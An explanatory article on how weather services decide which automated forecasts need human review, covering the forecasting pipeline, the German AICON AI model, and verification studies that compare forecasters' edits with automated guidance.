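# Human Oversight of Automated Weather Forecasts: Deciding Which Cases Are Routine

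## How a weather forecast is made and where people can step in

Computers have done a growing share of weather forecasting for sixty years. The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, began numerical prediction in 1965, according to its *AI in weather science*. A weather service can now take a forecast from measurement to published text with no human editing. An *automated forecast* is one that comes from models and statistical correction and that no person has edited. The *official forecast* is the one a weather service issues, whether or not a forecaster has changed it. As automated forecasts have improved, several services have asked whether their forecasters should leave routine cases to automation and spend their time on difficult or dangerous weather. Deciding which cases are routine requires knowing how a forecast is made and at which steps a person can change it.

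### From observations to the public text

Suppose it is Monday, and a service wants to publish Thursday's maximum temperature for one inland town.

A forecast starts with observations, mainly from satellites, radar, weather balloons, surface stations and aircraft (American Meteorological Society, 2021). Software discards readings that look wrong and merges the rest with a recent model forecast, which fills the gaps between instruments. The result is the analysis, a complete estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication*, describe these steps as mostly automated, because people could not check that much data by hand. A forecaster can still compare the analysis with a satellite image and notice a region where the model's starting point is wrong. Forecasters seldom correct the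 analysis itself, but the mismatch gives them a reason to distrust the forecast that follows.

A model then carries the analysis forward to Thursday. A *physics-based model* computes future weather by solving equations for the atmosphere. An *AI weather model* has learned from past weather data how the atmosphere develops. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *AICON*, describe one built at the German weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst, on the same 13-kilometre global grid as ICON, the service's physics-based model. AICON takes the state of the atmosphere now and three hours ago and returns the state three hours ahead:

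(x at t − 3 h, x at t) → x at t + 3 h

To reach Thursday afternoon from Monday afternoon, the computer feeds the output back in as input and repeats the step 24 times.

The developers trained AICON to minimise a weighted form of the *mean squared error*, the average of the squared differences between forecast and observation (in training, a reconstruction of past weather takes the place of the observations). For N forecasts f and observations o:

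MSE = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

Training on squared error tends to smooth forecasts and flatten their extremes, which matters for dangerous weather. Suppose a front is equally likely to reach the town before or after noon, and the maximum will be 20 °C if it arrives before and 30 °C if it arrives after. A forecast of 25 °C is five degrees off either way, so its expected squared error is 25. A forecast of 30 °C is perfect half the time and ten degrees off otherwise, so its expected squared error is 50. The forecast of 25 °C scores better, even though that temperature will not occur. Over many such cases, training tends to pull forecasts toward these intermediate values. Göcke and colleagues found smoother fields and weaker extremes in AICON than in ICON.

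A weather service runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions, which gives an ensemble of forecasts. Nobody adjusts the simulated atmosphere during these runs. *Ensemble spread* is how far apart the forecasts for the same time are. If nearly all of them put the town between 29 °C and 31 °C on Thursday, the spread is small. If they range from 20 °C to 31 °C, something such as the timing of that front is still uncertain, and a forecaster has more to do. Stuart and colleagues point out that a forecaster who remembers similar situations may judge one cluster of forecasts more likely than another. They also warn that most ensembles need calibration before anyone can rely on their probabilities, so a small spread suggests an easy forecast but doesn't guarantee one.

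The next step is statistical correction. Models make recurring errors, such as running too cool in a particular valley on sunny days, and regression equations fitted to past forecasts can remove much of the error. The long-established American version is called model output statistics, or MOS. People notice this step mostly when it is missing. *A Human Over the Loop Forecast Paradigm at The Weather Company (TWC)*, by Rose, Eck and colleagues, includes responses to a June 2015 survey of forecasters at this private US company. One forecaster complained that the old system had corrected for models that were running warm or cold but its replacement did not, so forecast temperatures in the Southeast were too high.

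A *consensus blend* combines several models after correcting their usual errors. If m is each model's forecast, b its usual error and w its weight, with the weights adding up to one, the simplest version is:

blend = Σ w (m − b)

Three models might forecast 29, 32 and 27 °C for the town. If the first usually runs one degree too cool, the second two degrees too warm and the third two degrees too cool, the corrected values are 30, 30 and 29 °C, and their equally weighted average is 29.7 °C. The US National Weather Service's National Blend of Models is an operational system of this kind. A person can step in at this stage by changing the weights, which alters every forecast that uses them.

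The blend appears on the forecaster's screen as *guidance*, the model output a forecaster sees before deciding what to issue. At the National Weather Service, it fills a grid in an editing program, where forecasters change values. A forecaster who expects dry ground and clear skies to push the town to 32 °C can raise the forecast temperature. This is an *intervention*, a change a forecaster makes to an automated forecast before the service issues it. At the Met Office, a team of senior meteorologists called the Expert Weather Hub advises on updates to model output and on how to refine the forecast.

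The last step is putting the forecast into words. Software can turn a grid of numbers into sentences, but people still write many of them. Bell, in *The Met Office just taught AI to watch weather data*, reports that meteorologists at the Met Office draft nearly 300 text products, and that the service has been testing whether AI could do some of this work.

On Thursday evening the service learns what the temperature was and can begin *verification*, which means systematically comparing forecasts with observations. The *lead day* is the number of days between issuing a forecast and the day it describes, so Monday's forecast for Thursday has a lead of three. An improvement is worth one *lead day of skill* if it makes the three-day forecast as accurate as the two-day forecast was before. A *threshold-weighted score* counts errors only where they matter for values beyond a chosen threshold. With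 a threshold of 35 °C, forecasting 20 °C on a day that reaches 22 °C adds no penalty, while forecasting 33 °C on a day that reaches 38 °C adds a substantial one. People also choose which score to use, and that choice can determine in advance whether the forecasters' work seems worthwhile.

### Four ways to divide the work

Services have combined these points of entry into arrangements that differ in what happens when the forecaster does nothing.

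In the oldest arrangement, a forecaster reviews and edits every forecast before it is published. The Weather Company worked more or less like this until 2014. Rose and colleagues put the delay between the arrival of guidance and publication at two hours or more, and one forecaster recalled needing up to two hours to finish the first 60 hours of the forecast for a third of the country. During that time the weather changes and newer model runs arrive, so an edit has to improve the forecast by more than the delay worsens it.

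A service can instead edit by exception, which means the automated forecast goes out unless a forecaster finds a reason to change it. The service then needs to define what counts as a good reason, as the Australian Bureau of Meteorology has done in an explicit rule. Editing by exception also exposes the service to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, Stuart and colleagues wrote in 2022 that high-resolution models now produce images of storms that look almost exactly like a radar picture, and that this realism can lead a forecaster to treat the images as fact.

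In July 2014, The Weather Company launched a third design, which it called "human over the loop". Management had considered full automation, but the company's meteorologists persuaded them that people still added value in roughly the first 60 hours of a forecast, especially for precipitation and unusual weather. As a compromise, the meteorologists could keep intervening as long as they never caused a delay, so the system allowed no time for them to check the guidance before it moved to the next step.

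Forecasters there now draw a shape on a map and attach an instruction instead of overwriting numbers. The software applies the instruction only when a customer requests a forecast. The instruction can be a filter, which constrains the numbers, a qualifier, which adds wording such as "scattered frost" without changing them, or a blurb, which is a free-form message about local conditions. Forecasters can also change the weights the system uses to blend precipitation forecasts. Rose and colleagues illustrate a filter with a fictional shift in late October. The forecaster expects snow near Lake Superior but doubts that it will settle by the shore during the day, so he draws a shape around the coast, restricts it to places below 800 feet, and picks a filter that reduces the ratio of snow depth to water to almost zero. The filter leaves temperature and precipitation unchanged and expires at nightfall.

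An ordinary edit replaces one number, but a filter keeps acting on later model runs, including ones the forecaster has not seen, so it is closer to a setting than to a correction. According to the survey, filters saved a great deal of time (one respondent cut those two hours to about thirty minutes) but made the results harder to see. Forecasters described clicking on one point after another to find out what customers were getting, while the chance of rain at a given place jumped from 80 to 20 to 60 percent. Verification scores improved in the first year, but Rose and colleagues credit much of that to a better core forecast system, so we cannot tell from the scores what the new division of labour achieved.

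Finally, a forecast can be published without a forecaster reviewing it. The American Meteorological Society notes that many smartphone applications show forecasts straight from computer systems. No one judges the forecast for a particular day, but people have still chosen the models, set the corrections and decided what to publish, which is why Stuart and colleagues insist that automation is never autonomous.

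### What "routine" can mean

A single service can use all four arrangements. The word "routine" causes confusion when the service decides which forecast gets which treatment, because people use it to mean three different things.

Calling a forecast routine can mean that the weather is easy to predict. The opposite is a *hard case*, a forecast for which the automated output is unusually likely to be wrong. "Routine" can also mean that people do not improve the forecast, which depends on the forecasters as well as the weather. Purcell describes a ten-week experiment in the autumn of 2004 on Environment Canada's automated extended forecasts. These had drawn many complaints, especially from meteorologists who thought they could do considerably better, so a meteorologist tested whether changing the forecasts would improve them. The changes helped, but the gains were small and, in Purcell's account,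 easy to automate.

*The Possible Future Role of Humans in Weather Forecasting*, an essay on the website of the US National Severe Storms Laboratory, reaches a similar view of American temperature guidance by counting the forecasts worth correcting. A place has two temperature forecasts a day, a maximum and a minimum, or 730 a year. The essay assumes that correcting an error of 5 °F (just under 3 °C) or less is worth nothing to the user, except perhaps close to freezing. On that assumption, a forecaster can add value to at most one maximum and one minimum a week, about one forecast in seven, and can make a big difference perhaps 14 times a year. These figures describe MOS, an older system than today's blends, and they depend heavily on the 5 °F cut-off, which an electricity company, for example, might set differently.

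In the third sense, weather is routine if it is not likely to cause serious harm or disruption, regardless of how hard it is to predict. Weather that is likely to do so is called *high-impact weather*.

Weather that is hard to predict isn't always dangerous, and a person can't always improve the forecast. Every model may agree on a heatwave five days ahead, and a forecaster may have nothing to add, but the heat is still dangerous. The American Meteorological Society calls heat the leading cause of weather-related deaths in the United States and cites estimates of 5,600 to 12,000 a year. A forecast that puts a light shower in the wrong valley is a bad one, but the error hardly matters. When The Weather Company's system had a warm bias, the weather itself may have been perfectly predictable, and a person who had noticed the bias could have improved the forecast in a minute. In some hard cases,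 such as predicting the exact position of a thunderstorm several days ahead, people do no better than the machine, so sending the forecast to them adds delay without improving it.

From here on, a *routine case* is a forecast for which the expected benefit of human attention does not justify the time and effort it takes. That benefit depends on how much a person is likely to improve the forecast and how much the improvement matters to somebody, so difficulty alone does not determine whether a case is routine. Attention can include advising people as well as editing the forecast, so the heatwave forecast may be routine for the person who adjusts temperatures but not for the person who has to advise hospitals.

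### The dispute over routine work

Meteorologists have argued for half a century about what forecasters should do with the time that automation frees. One camp would take them off routine editing so they can concentrate on dangerous weather and on the people who use forecasts. *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process* (Stuart, Market and colleagues, 2006) summarised a two-day forum in Seattle that drew as many as 200 forecasters, managers and researchers. Many of them complained that producing graphics and text could crowd out the study of the weather itself. One suggestion was that meteorologists should become "forecast managers", like airline pilots who let the aircraft fly itself but take over at takeoff, at landing or when a computer fails. A main theme was that forecasters would probably become communicators, and Stuart and colleagues thought that better communication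 might now add more to the value of forecasts than further gains in accuracy. In line with the pilot comparison, one Weather Company forecaster said in 2015 that it had been very easy to trust the system with routine forecasts and concentrate on the trickier ones.

The other camp doubts that forecasters can do well on dangerous days if they haven't forecast on ordinary ones. *Chuck Doswell comments* (2011), a post on a weather blog, reprints a 1977 warning by Len Snellman, then head of scientific services for the National Weather Service's Western Region. Snellman saw colleagues accepting the computer's guidance and merely putting it into words, a habit he called "meteorological cancer". He complained that "forecasters are operating more as communicators and less as meteorologists", much the same change that the Seattle forum foresaw as a sensible career path.

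The 2006 article provides some of the best support for this side. It argues that forecasters experienced in diagnosis and prognosis (working out what the atmosphere is doing and what it will do next) add most to computer guidance when high-impact weather is imminent, and that forecasters who rely mainly on guidance and don't learn from past events will not develop that skill. The 2022 article predicts that as guidance becomes more accurate, forecasters will edit it only for high-impact events, but will still need an understanding of the atmosphere rooted in operational experience. It does not explain how they will get that experience when they do so little editing. Forecasters fear that they will gradually lose skill, and the comparison with pilots does not remove that fear, because pilots are useful in an emergency only if they can still fly.

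Both articles report practitioners' views, one from a forum and the other from webinars and panels, which are good evidence of what the profession believes but weak evidence of how editing affects skill. The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Stuart and colleagues distinguish experience in the mechanics of producing a forecast from experience in diagnosis, and hardly anyone defends changing a temperature by one degree as a way to learn. The camps disagree about whether forecasters would keep diagnosing the weather every day if no forecast depended on it, and whether training could replace that practice if they stopped.

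### AI weather models in operation in late 2026

The argument over when people should step in began when forecasts relied on physics-based models and simple statistics. AI weather models are now part of the process too, though more so in some countries than in others.

The German weather service began running AICON, an AI model, around the clock on 2 September 2025 and made it fully operational on 2 March 2026, after its forecasters had spent months comparing it with other models. The service now bases its weather warnings partly on AICON's output. By Göcke and colleagues' own account, it was among the first national services to go this far. AICON has not replaced the physics-based model ICON and still depends on it. AICON starts each forecast from ICON's analysis and was trained on a reconstruction of past weather made with ICON.

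In verification from March 2025 to February 2026, AICON was more accurate than ICON on most surface variables in the first days of the forecast, more clearly in summer than in winter, but less accurate on surface pressure beyond about the second day. It tends to underestimate strong winds and tropical cyclones. Beyond about 72 hours, it also produces unrealistically heavy rain at the same isolated points along coastlines. A person looking at the map could recognise this fault at once, but it would barely affect a global average.

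AICON is also more consistent from run to run than ICON, on a measure that adds up every step by which a new forecast moves away from the eventual outcome. Göcke and colleagues suggest that forecasters and users may find such a forecast more trustworthy, which is plausible given the complaints at The Weather Company about numbers that jumped with every model run. But a consistent model can still underestimate a storm's strength, and a forecaster who mistakes consistency for accuracy would be least inclined to step in when a storm is stronger than AICON predicts.

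Britain has moved more slowly. The Met Office said in its 2026 statement *Exploring future forecasting* that physics-based prediction still underpins its forecasts and severe weather warnings. Its scientists are assessing WeatherNext 3, Google's latest AI weather model, only in experimental settings. The Met Office is still developing FastNet, an AI model, with the Alan Turing Institute, and uses the physics-based Momentum model for operational forecasts. It expects future systems to combine the two kinds of model, with meteorologists interpreting the output, partly because AI models may struggle with rare or extreme events. In the Met Office's *‘AI enables collaboration at a deeper level’*, its chief AI officer, Kirstine Dale, said that because people rely on the warnings, AI forecasts must be verified, transparent and demonstrably fit for purpose before anyone uses them operationally.

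## Measuring whether forecasters improve automated forecasts in ordinary weather

Dale's condition that someone should verify AI forecasts before anyone relies on them also applies to the changes forecasters make. Whether a case is routine depends partly on how much a person is likely to improve the forecast. For everyday temperature, wind and rain, a weather service can measure this by keeping both the automated forecast and the official forecast that replaced it, then checking which was closer to what happened.

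The Australian Bureau of Meteorology had no suitable tool for assessing its public forecasts, so it started building one in 2015. *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* (Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system, called Jive, grew from a research project into an operational service in 2022. Jive stores the official forecasts beside several automated alternatives and the readings from automatic weather stations. Managers and forecasters deciding what to automate use one set of dashboards to compare automated and official forecasts over several months. Forecasters use another set to check how they did over the past few days. Staff who write code can run their own comparisons, and by February 2024 more than 500 people, about a quarter of the Bureau's workforce, had done so.

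### Defining the forecast

For many years the Bureau had not settled what a forecast wind speed meant. A forecast of 30 km/h at 3 pm could mean the wind at exactly three o'clock or the strongest wind in the hour around it. It could also be a median estimate, or a cautious one that the wind would exceed only one time in ten. The Bureau's automated forecasts aimed at the median sustained wind at the stated time. Its forecasters aimed closer to the peak sustained wind within the hour, because the peak was more useful for wind warnings and some fire danger products.

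If the wind is 25 km/h at three o'clock and peaks at 32 km/h during that hour, an automated forecast of 25 for the three o'clock wind and an official forecast of 32 for the peak are both perfect. Measured against the three o'clock reading, however, the official forecast has a squared error of 49 and the automated one has none. Measuring against the peak reverses the result. More data would not settle who forecasts wind better, because the two forecasts predict different quantities.

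The mismatch became obvious once staff could see both sets of forecasts on Jive's dashboards, and the Bureau split the forecast into two versions: the expected ten-minute mean wind at the stated time, and the expected peak ten-minute mean within half an hour either side. The two were closely related in past observations, so the Jive team fitted a straight line that converts the first into the second. They tested the conversion on forecasts for September to November 2019 against the observed hourly peak at stations across Australia. The converted forecasts had a lower mean squared error than both the official forecasts and the old automated ones at every lead day.

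The formula beat the old automated forecasts, but this proves little because they were never designed to predict the peak. It also beat the official forecasts, which is more informative because forecasters had been aiming close to the peak by hand. The formula could therefore do part of what had looked like human judgement, and the Bureau has since built it into its editing software.

### Keeping and matching both versions

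To measure what its forecasters contribute, a weather service needs a copy of each forecast from before anyone edited it. Without that copy, it can measure only the accuracy of the forecasts it issues. The Bureau's editing software generates AutoFcst, a full automated alternative to the official forecast, and Jive stores both.

Full automation leaves no human forecasts to compare with the automated ones. Purcell and Carlsen explain that the Canadian centre that ran the 2004 experiment on extended forecasts had this problem after automating them in 2001. The centre offered to score any unofficial changes that meteorologists submitted in real time. Meteorologists kept complaining about the automated forecasts, but for more than three years nobody formally took up the offer. A service that stops editing its automated forecasts therefore won't know whether its forecasters could still improve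 them unless somebody keeps forecasting in parallel.

Next, the service has to match the two versions by place, time and lead day. If one forecast is missing for a station and hour, Jive drops the other too. If a busy office failed to file its forecasts on stormy days, an unmatched average would compare the forecasters' easy days with all of the machine's days and make the forecasters look better than they are. Missing data can also spoil comparisons between years. *Comparative Verification of Guidance and Local Aviation/Public Weather Forecasts* (Carter, Bocchieri and colleagues, 1982) lacks much of the data on American local forecasts for January and February 1982, partly because of a new reporting code. It had 56 percent fewer cases for rain probabilities in the Western Region than the winter before, so it does not compare that winter's rain and temperature scores with earlier ones.

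The service must also decide what to check forecasts against. One option is a gridded analysis, which covers the whole map but smooths out local detail. Australian forecasters told the Jive team that they would trust the results more if the team used station readings. The available rainfall analyses were also a poor match for the forecasts, because they added up rain over the 24 hours to 9 am local time, while the forecasts covered a day that ended around midnight. The team used station readings but excluded stations that did not represent their surroundings, such as one on the edge of an exposed cliff. For one comparison of rain forecasts, the team also excluded every reading of exactly 0.2 mm, because dew can produce that reading on a dry morning.

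American forecasters have raised a similar objection. Just and Foley (2020), in *Streamlining the graphical forecast process*, report that the National Blend of Models uses the same gridded analysis to correct its errors and to judge the result, and that some forecasters think the analysis dampens the readings from airport stations. Just and Foley reply that airports are open places where few people live, so their readings may not represent what most people experience. That is a fair point, but using one analysis for both purposes still favours the automated forecast, because the blend is corrected to match the analysis, including its errors. A forecaster who correctly predicts the thermometer reading scores worse where the analysis differs from it.

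### Choosing a score

Once the service has defined the forecast, the definition determines which score is fair. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know beforehand, the temperature tomorrow has an average μ and a variance σ². The expected squared error of a forecast f is then:

E(f − o)² = (f − μ)² + σ²

The expected squared error of a forecast f is σ² + (f − μ)², where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the possible outcomes. No forecaster can reduce σ², and the other term is zero when f equals μ, so mean squared error favours forecasters who give the mean. Loveday and colleagues mostly report it for this reason. For a forecast of the median, the matching score is the mean absolute error, the average size of the errors. A forecaster who deliberately aims high for safety will do worse on both scores, even if users welcome the caution.

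For a probability, such as a 70 percent chance of rain, the usual choice is the *Brier score*:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

The Brier score of a rain forecast is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 on a wet day and 0.49 on a dry one. If it rains on a fraction q of the days with forecast p, the average score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. Forecasters therefore do best by stating the probability they believe. Counting correct forecasts of rain or no rain would not give them this incentive, because 51 percent and 99 percent would both count as "rain".

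### Testing the difference

Suppose a service has 200 matched days of maximum temperature forecasts for one town. The mean squared error is 4.0 for the automated forecasts and 3.8 for the official ones, so the forecasters seem to have cut it by 5 percent. To find out whether luck could explain this, the service subtracts the official squared error from the automated one on each day. The 200 differences average 0.2. If their standard deviation is 2.0, the standard error of the average is:

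2.0 / √200 ≈ 0.14

The gain is about 1.4 standard errors above zero, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.48, so the forecasters may have made the forecasts slightly worse or improved them by as much as 12 percent. The service therefore cannot yet tell whether the edits help. If the average gain and scatter stayed the same, it would need about 385 days of data for the gain to become significant.

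Even that is optimistic, because the calculation treats the days as independent. Weather patterns last for days, and a forecaster who correctly distrusts the model's handling of a stalled high on Monday will probably improve on the forecast again on Tuesday. The 200 days therefore hold less information than the calculation assumes. Adding stations also helps less than one might expect, because a front that arrives late is late for every town in the district. If the differences at any two of fifty stations have a correlation of 0.5, the fifty together provide about as much information as two independent stations.

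The *Diebold-Mariano test* allows for the dependence between days. It uses the same daily differences but a different standard error:

standard error = √(V / n), where V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …)

In this formula, γ₀ is the ordinary variance of the differences, γ₁ is the covariance between differences one day apart, γ₂ is the covariance between differences two days apart, and so on. In the example, γ₀ is 4.0. If differences on neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.3 and those further apart are uncorrelated, γ₁ is 1.2 and V is 6.4. The standard error rises from 0.14 to 0.18, so the gain is now only 1.1 standard errors, and the service would need more than 600 days. Loveday and colleagues use a modified version of this test that also allows for dependence between stations.

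The test doesn't correct for the number of comparisons a user makes. Someone who checks seven regions at seven lead days on the dashboards makes 49 comparisons, and two or three of them would be expected to look significant even if editing had no effect anywhere. A dashboard is useful for finding patterns to investigate, but the service should confirm a pattern on a later season before it changes anything.

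### Why the opponent decides the result

In ERR News' *Weatherman*, Taimar Ala, who heads Estonia's Environmental Agency, estimates that human expertise improves today's model forecasts by about 10 percent, and sometimes by 18 percent. He may be right, but he doesn't say which model he means, how he scored the forecasts or how much later the forecasters issued theirs. An American study shows that the measured improvement depends heavily on those details.

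In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (2014), Novak, Bailey and colleagues examined two decades of work by forecasters at the National Weather Service's national centre for rain and medium-range forecasts. They scored rain forecasts with the threat score, which divides the number of places where an event was correctly forecast by the number where it was forecast, occurred, or both. The event was at least one inch (25.4 mm) of rain in 24 hours, on the first day of the forecast. They compared the forecasters with two American models, the North American Mesoscale model (NAM) and the Global Forecast System (GFS), with the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and with an ensemble that combined several models and corrected their usual errors. The forecasters issued their overnight forecast at 10:00 UTC.

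| Automated forecast | Ready at (UTC) | Hours before the forecasters' | Years compared | Forecasters' improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAM | 03:00 | 7 | 1993–2012 | 20–40% |
| GFS | 05:00 | 5 | 1993–2012 | 20–40% |
| ECMWF model | 07:00 | 3 | 2008–2012 | 5–15% |
| Corrected ensemble | 09:00 | 1 | 2012 | No significant difference |

The same forecasters did the same job in every row, but their measured contribution ranges from large in the first row to undetectable in the last, depending on the forecast they were compared with. The last row is more relevant than the first to deciding whether to keep them editing rain forecasts or move them to other work, because the corrected ensemble was the strongest forecast the service could have issued without them.

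The automated forecasts also get newer from the top of the table to the bottom. Part of the forecasters' advantage over the NAM run came from having newer information, since by 10:00 they could look at hours of radar and satellite images that the run had not used. This gives the public a better forecast at 10:00 than at 03:00, but it is not evidence of better judgement. A fair test gives both sides the same information and the same deadline. Novak and colleagues came close to this with the corrected ensemble, which used the models that the forecasters also had and was ready about an hour before the forecasters' deadline.

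Novak and colleagues also compared the forecasters' preliminary forecast of maximum temperatures, issued at 14:00 UTC, with statistically corrected GFS guidance (MOS) that used newer data and did not become available until 18:00. From 2007 to 2012, at 448 places, the forecasters' average error was still 4 to 5 percent smaller. This is good evidence that people could beat GFS MOS, but MOS used only one model, and the forecasters could also see others, including ECMWF's. Novak and colleagues corrected the average of ECMWF's ensemble for its usual errors. In 2012, this corrected average was significantly better than the forecasters' final version for days five to seven, even though the forecasters issued that version nine hours after the ensemble became available.

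Having later data does not always make forecasters more accurate than automated guidance. In the American comparison of 1981–82, local forecasters could use surface observations taken as late as two hours before the first forecast time. Carter and colleagues noticed that many of the forecasts of rain, snow or freezing rain in their sample were obvious, since on some days in the South, for instance, any precipitation would clearly be rain. They therefore also scored separately the cases in which the forecaster and the guidance disagreed. At 18 hours ahead, the guidance was right in 52.5 percent of these cases and the forecaster in 37.5 percent. The gap was much smaller across the full sample because it included the easy cases, on which the two agreed.

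Raw models are also a weak baseline because a forecaster can beat them on mean squared error just by smoothing their output, without any insight into the day's weather. ECMWF's user guide warns, in *Comparison of deterministic forecasts generated by computer models and manual methods*, that modellers and forecasters have different aims. Modellers try to represent every feature of the atmosphere, including small ones that nobody can predict a week ahead. Experienced forecasters tone down the features they don't trust, which reduces their average error. Averaging several models does much the same smoothing automatically, so a forecaster needs some insight beyond smoothing to beat a consensus blend.

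*Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts* (Baars and Mass, 2005) compared human forecasters with a simple average of the MOS forecasts from three models, using temperature and precipitation forecasts for 29 American locations from August 2003 to August 2004. The average matched or beat the forecasters at nearly every location, and weighting the three MOS forecasts by their past performance did better still. The forecasters did best against MOS on the first day of the forecast and when temperatures were far from normal.

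Novak and colleagues also found that larger changes helped more. In 2012, forecasters' many small adjustments to MOS temperatures reduced the error by about 5 percent. Their rare changes of more than 8 °F (4.4 °C) usually went in the right direction and reduced it by about 15 percent. This suggests that forecasters can tell when MOS is badly wrong, and that a service might save time by discouraging small edits. But this comparison, too, was with MOS. A forecaster who changed a temperature by 10 °F may have recognised an unusual situation, or may only have noticed that ECMWF disagreed. Novak and colleagues call for tests against better guidance before anyone draws a firm conclusion.

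Both studies are older than today's National Blend of Models and the AI weather models, so their percentages do not apply to current automated forecasts. The forecasters' margin over the ECMWF model for rain nearly doubled in the five years after 2008, perhaps because they were learning when to depart from it. Better automation will therefore not necessarily shrink their margin each year. Novak and colleagues also did not account for the forecasters' time. A service needs to know how long the work takes before it can call a case routine, because a 5 percent gain may justify two minutes of work but not two hours.

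### Edits in Canada and Australia

Purcell and Carlsen report that over the five years to January 2001, meteorologists at Canada's Prairie centre reduced the average error in forecasts of maximum temperatures three days ahead by 0.15 degrees, to 4.01. Their changes made the forecasts of overnight minimums worse. Nobody planning a day would notice a difference of 0.15 degrees, and these results made it hard to argue against automating the forecasts.

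The centre tested its meteorologists' complaints in the autumn of 2004. Carlsen, who had the centre's best verification scores that year, revised the forecasts for five cities from 30 September to 15 December. He had to beat both the automated forecast and a crude automatic rule that corrected its most obvious faults. The rule made every sky forecast one or two categories cloudier and raised forecast maximums where necessary to make them at least nine degrees above the minimum. The season favoured Carlsen because the automated guidance was usually at its worst in autumn.

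Carlsen cut the total error by 4 percent, less than the 9 percent achieved by the crude rule. The automated forecast therefore had errors worth fixing, but fixing them took no meteorology. Carlsen improved the cloud forecast with 254 of his 310 changes, but the rule did almost as well. On precipitation, which the public cares about most, only 27 of his 75 changes were improvements, and he increased the error by about 7 percent. These results come from one forecaster in one autumn, so they can't represent forecasters in general. But without the rule as a second comparison, the centre would have concluded that a skilled meteorologist improved the forecast, and it might have put people back on the job.

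During the Northern Territory's 2016 dry season, from May to September, Australian forecasters regularly adjusted the automated temperature forecasts and made them less accurate. They didn't know this because they had no verification results at the time. After later seeing the results, forecasters and managers were persuaded to leave the automated temperatures mostly alone. According to Loveday and colleagues, this improved the forecasts by more than one lead day of skill at the shorter lead times in the following seasons. The size of this gain is less certain than the harm done in 2016, because it comes from comparing different years and the guidance may also have improved in the meantime.

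This is also about the easiest case for automation, because a tropical dry season has long runs of similar days and a statistical correction learns best from frequent repetition. A forecaster who adjusts such a forecast is mostly adding noise. Just and Foley report a milder result across more of the Bureau's forecasts. The official forecasts were by and large comparable in quality to the output of FirstCutForecast, a standard procedure that builds a forecast from the Bureau's consensus blend. If unedited forecasts are about as accurate as edited ones, the edits are hard to justify on accuracy alone. The Bureau planned to replace that blend in mid-2024, so these results describe an older system.

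Forecasters did improve some Australian forecasts, including those of winds on mountain peaks and extreme heat in the Black Summer of 2019–20. Rain probabilities raise the question of what counts as a human contribution. Jive's dashboards showed that the automated chance of rain was too low on average. The editing software had a tool for stretching probabilities, which joins a few chosen points with straight lines. Suppose it rains on 40 percent of the days when the automated forecast gives a 30 percent chance. If the forecaster sets the tool to turn 30 into 40 and 60 into 70, it also turns 45 into 55. Correcting 30 to 40 improves the average Brier score on those days by (0.3 − 0.4)², or 0.01.

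Forecasters used Jive to find the best settings for each area, then applied the tool systematically and gained between half a lead day and a full lead day of skill on the Brier score. In a comparison of official and automated forecasts, the forecasters rightly get credit for this gain because they found and fixed the fault. But their useful work was choosing the settings. Applying the tool every day required no judgement about the weather, so the Bureau could leave it to software. A service that measures only whether official forecasts beat automated ones can't distinguish this kind of contribution from one that needs a person on shift.

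### Combining the forecasts by formula

So far the choice has been between the machine's forecast and the forecaster's version of it. A service can also treat the two as separate opinions and average them. This helps if each contains something the other lacks, and an American study of the 1980s tested whether that was so. The National Weather Service's *The Forecaster Contribution to the Forecast Product* (1989) is a summary of work by Murphy, Chen and Clemen, who analysed temperature forecasts from six offices between April 1980 and March 1986. They looked for the mixture that best fitted the observed temperature:

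temperature ≈ a + b₁ × MOS + b₂ × forecaster

The forecasters had seen MOS before they made their own forecasts, so the best weight for MOS would have been zero if they had used everything of value in it. On average it was 0.34, against 0.66 for the forecaster, and both weights were statistically significant in nearly all cases. The forecasters clearly added information, more in the cold half of the year than in the warm half, but they also left some of the information in MOS unused.

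Averaging gains most when the two forecasts make different mistakes. If both have an error variance of σ² and their errors have a correlation of r, the variance of the average is:

σ² (1 + r) / 2

If two unbiased forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging them reduces the mean squared error by 10 percent. In the American winter forecasts for the next day, the correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.91, so averaging could still improve accuracy even though forecasters had started from the guidance.

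*Combining Automated and Human Predictions* describes a 1,000-day real-time trial at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. From August 2005 to May 2008, Stern combined automated forecasts with the official forecasts for Melbourne, up to seven days ahead. In his example for the chance of rain, a statistical model gave 62 percent and the GFS implied 100 percent, which average to 81. He averaged that with the previous day's combined forecast of 65 percent to get 73, then averaged the 73 with the forecaster's official forecast of 47 percent to get 60. The official forecast therefore gets half the weight, the previous day's combined forecast a quarter, and the two automated forecasts an eighth each.

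Over the whole trial, the combined forecasts' mean squared error for temperature was 0.81 lower than that of the official forecasts, and they were right about rain or no rain 6.6 percent more often. For thunderstorms, which are rarer, they caught more but also raised more false alarms. *Increasing Forecast Accuracy by Mechanically Combining Human and Automated Predictions* (Stern, 2007) reports that, after the first 300 days, the combined forecasts caught 37.5 percent of days with thunderstorms, against 23.2 percent for the official forecasts. But 63.2 percent of the combined thunderstorm forecasts were false alarms, against 42.9 percent of the official ones. Stern's overall score for thunderstorms improved, though an airport manager might have preferred fewer false alarms.

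The official forecasters had also seen the automated guidance, so Stern's results suggest that people do worse than a formula at deciding how much weight to give it. The results are weaker evidence that including a forecaster's judgment improves the formula. The real-time figures compare the combination with the official forecast, and a combination of several good models might have done just as well. An earlier test on past forecasts gives better evidence that forecasters helped. The official forecasts explained 42.3 percent of the variation in the weather, the automated forecasts 43.2 percent, and the two together 50.2 percent. Forecasters at that time therefore added useful information even though they were no more accurate than the automated forecasts. Taking them off ordinary days would have lost that information, but keeping it would have meant paying them to forecast every day, and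 a service automates partly to avoid that cost.

### Forecasts that keep changing

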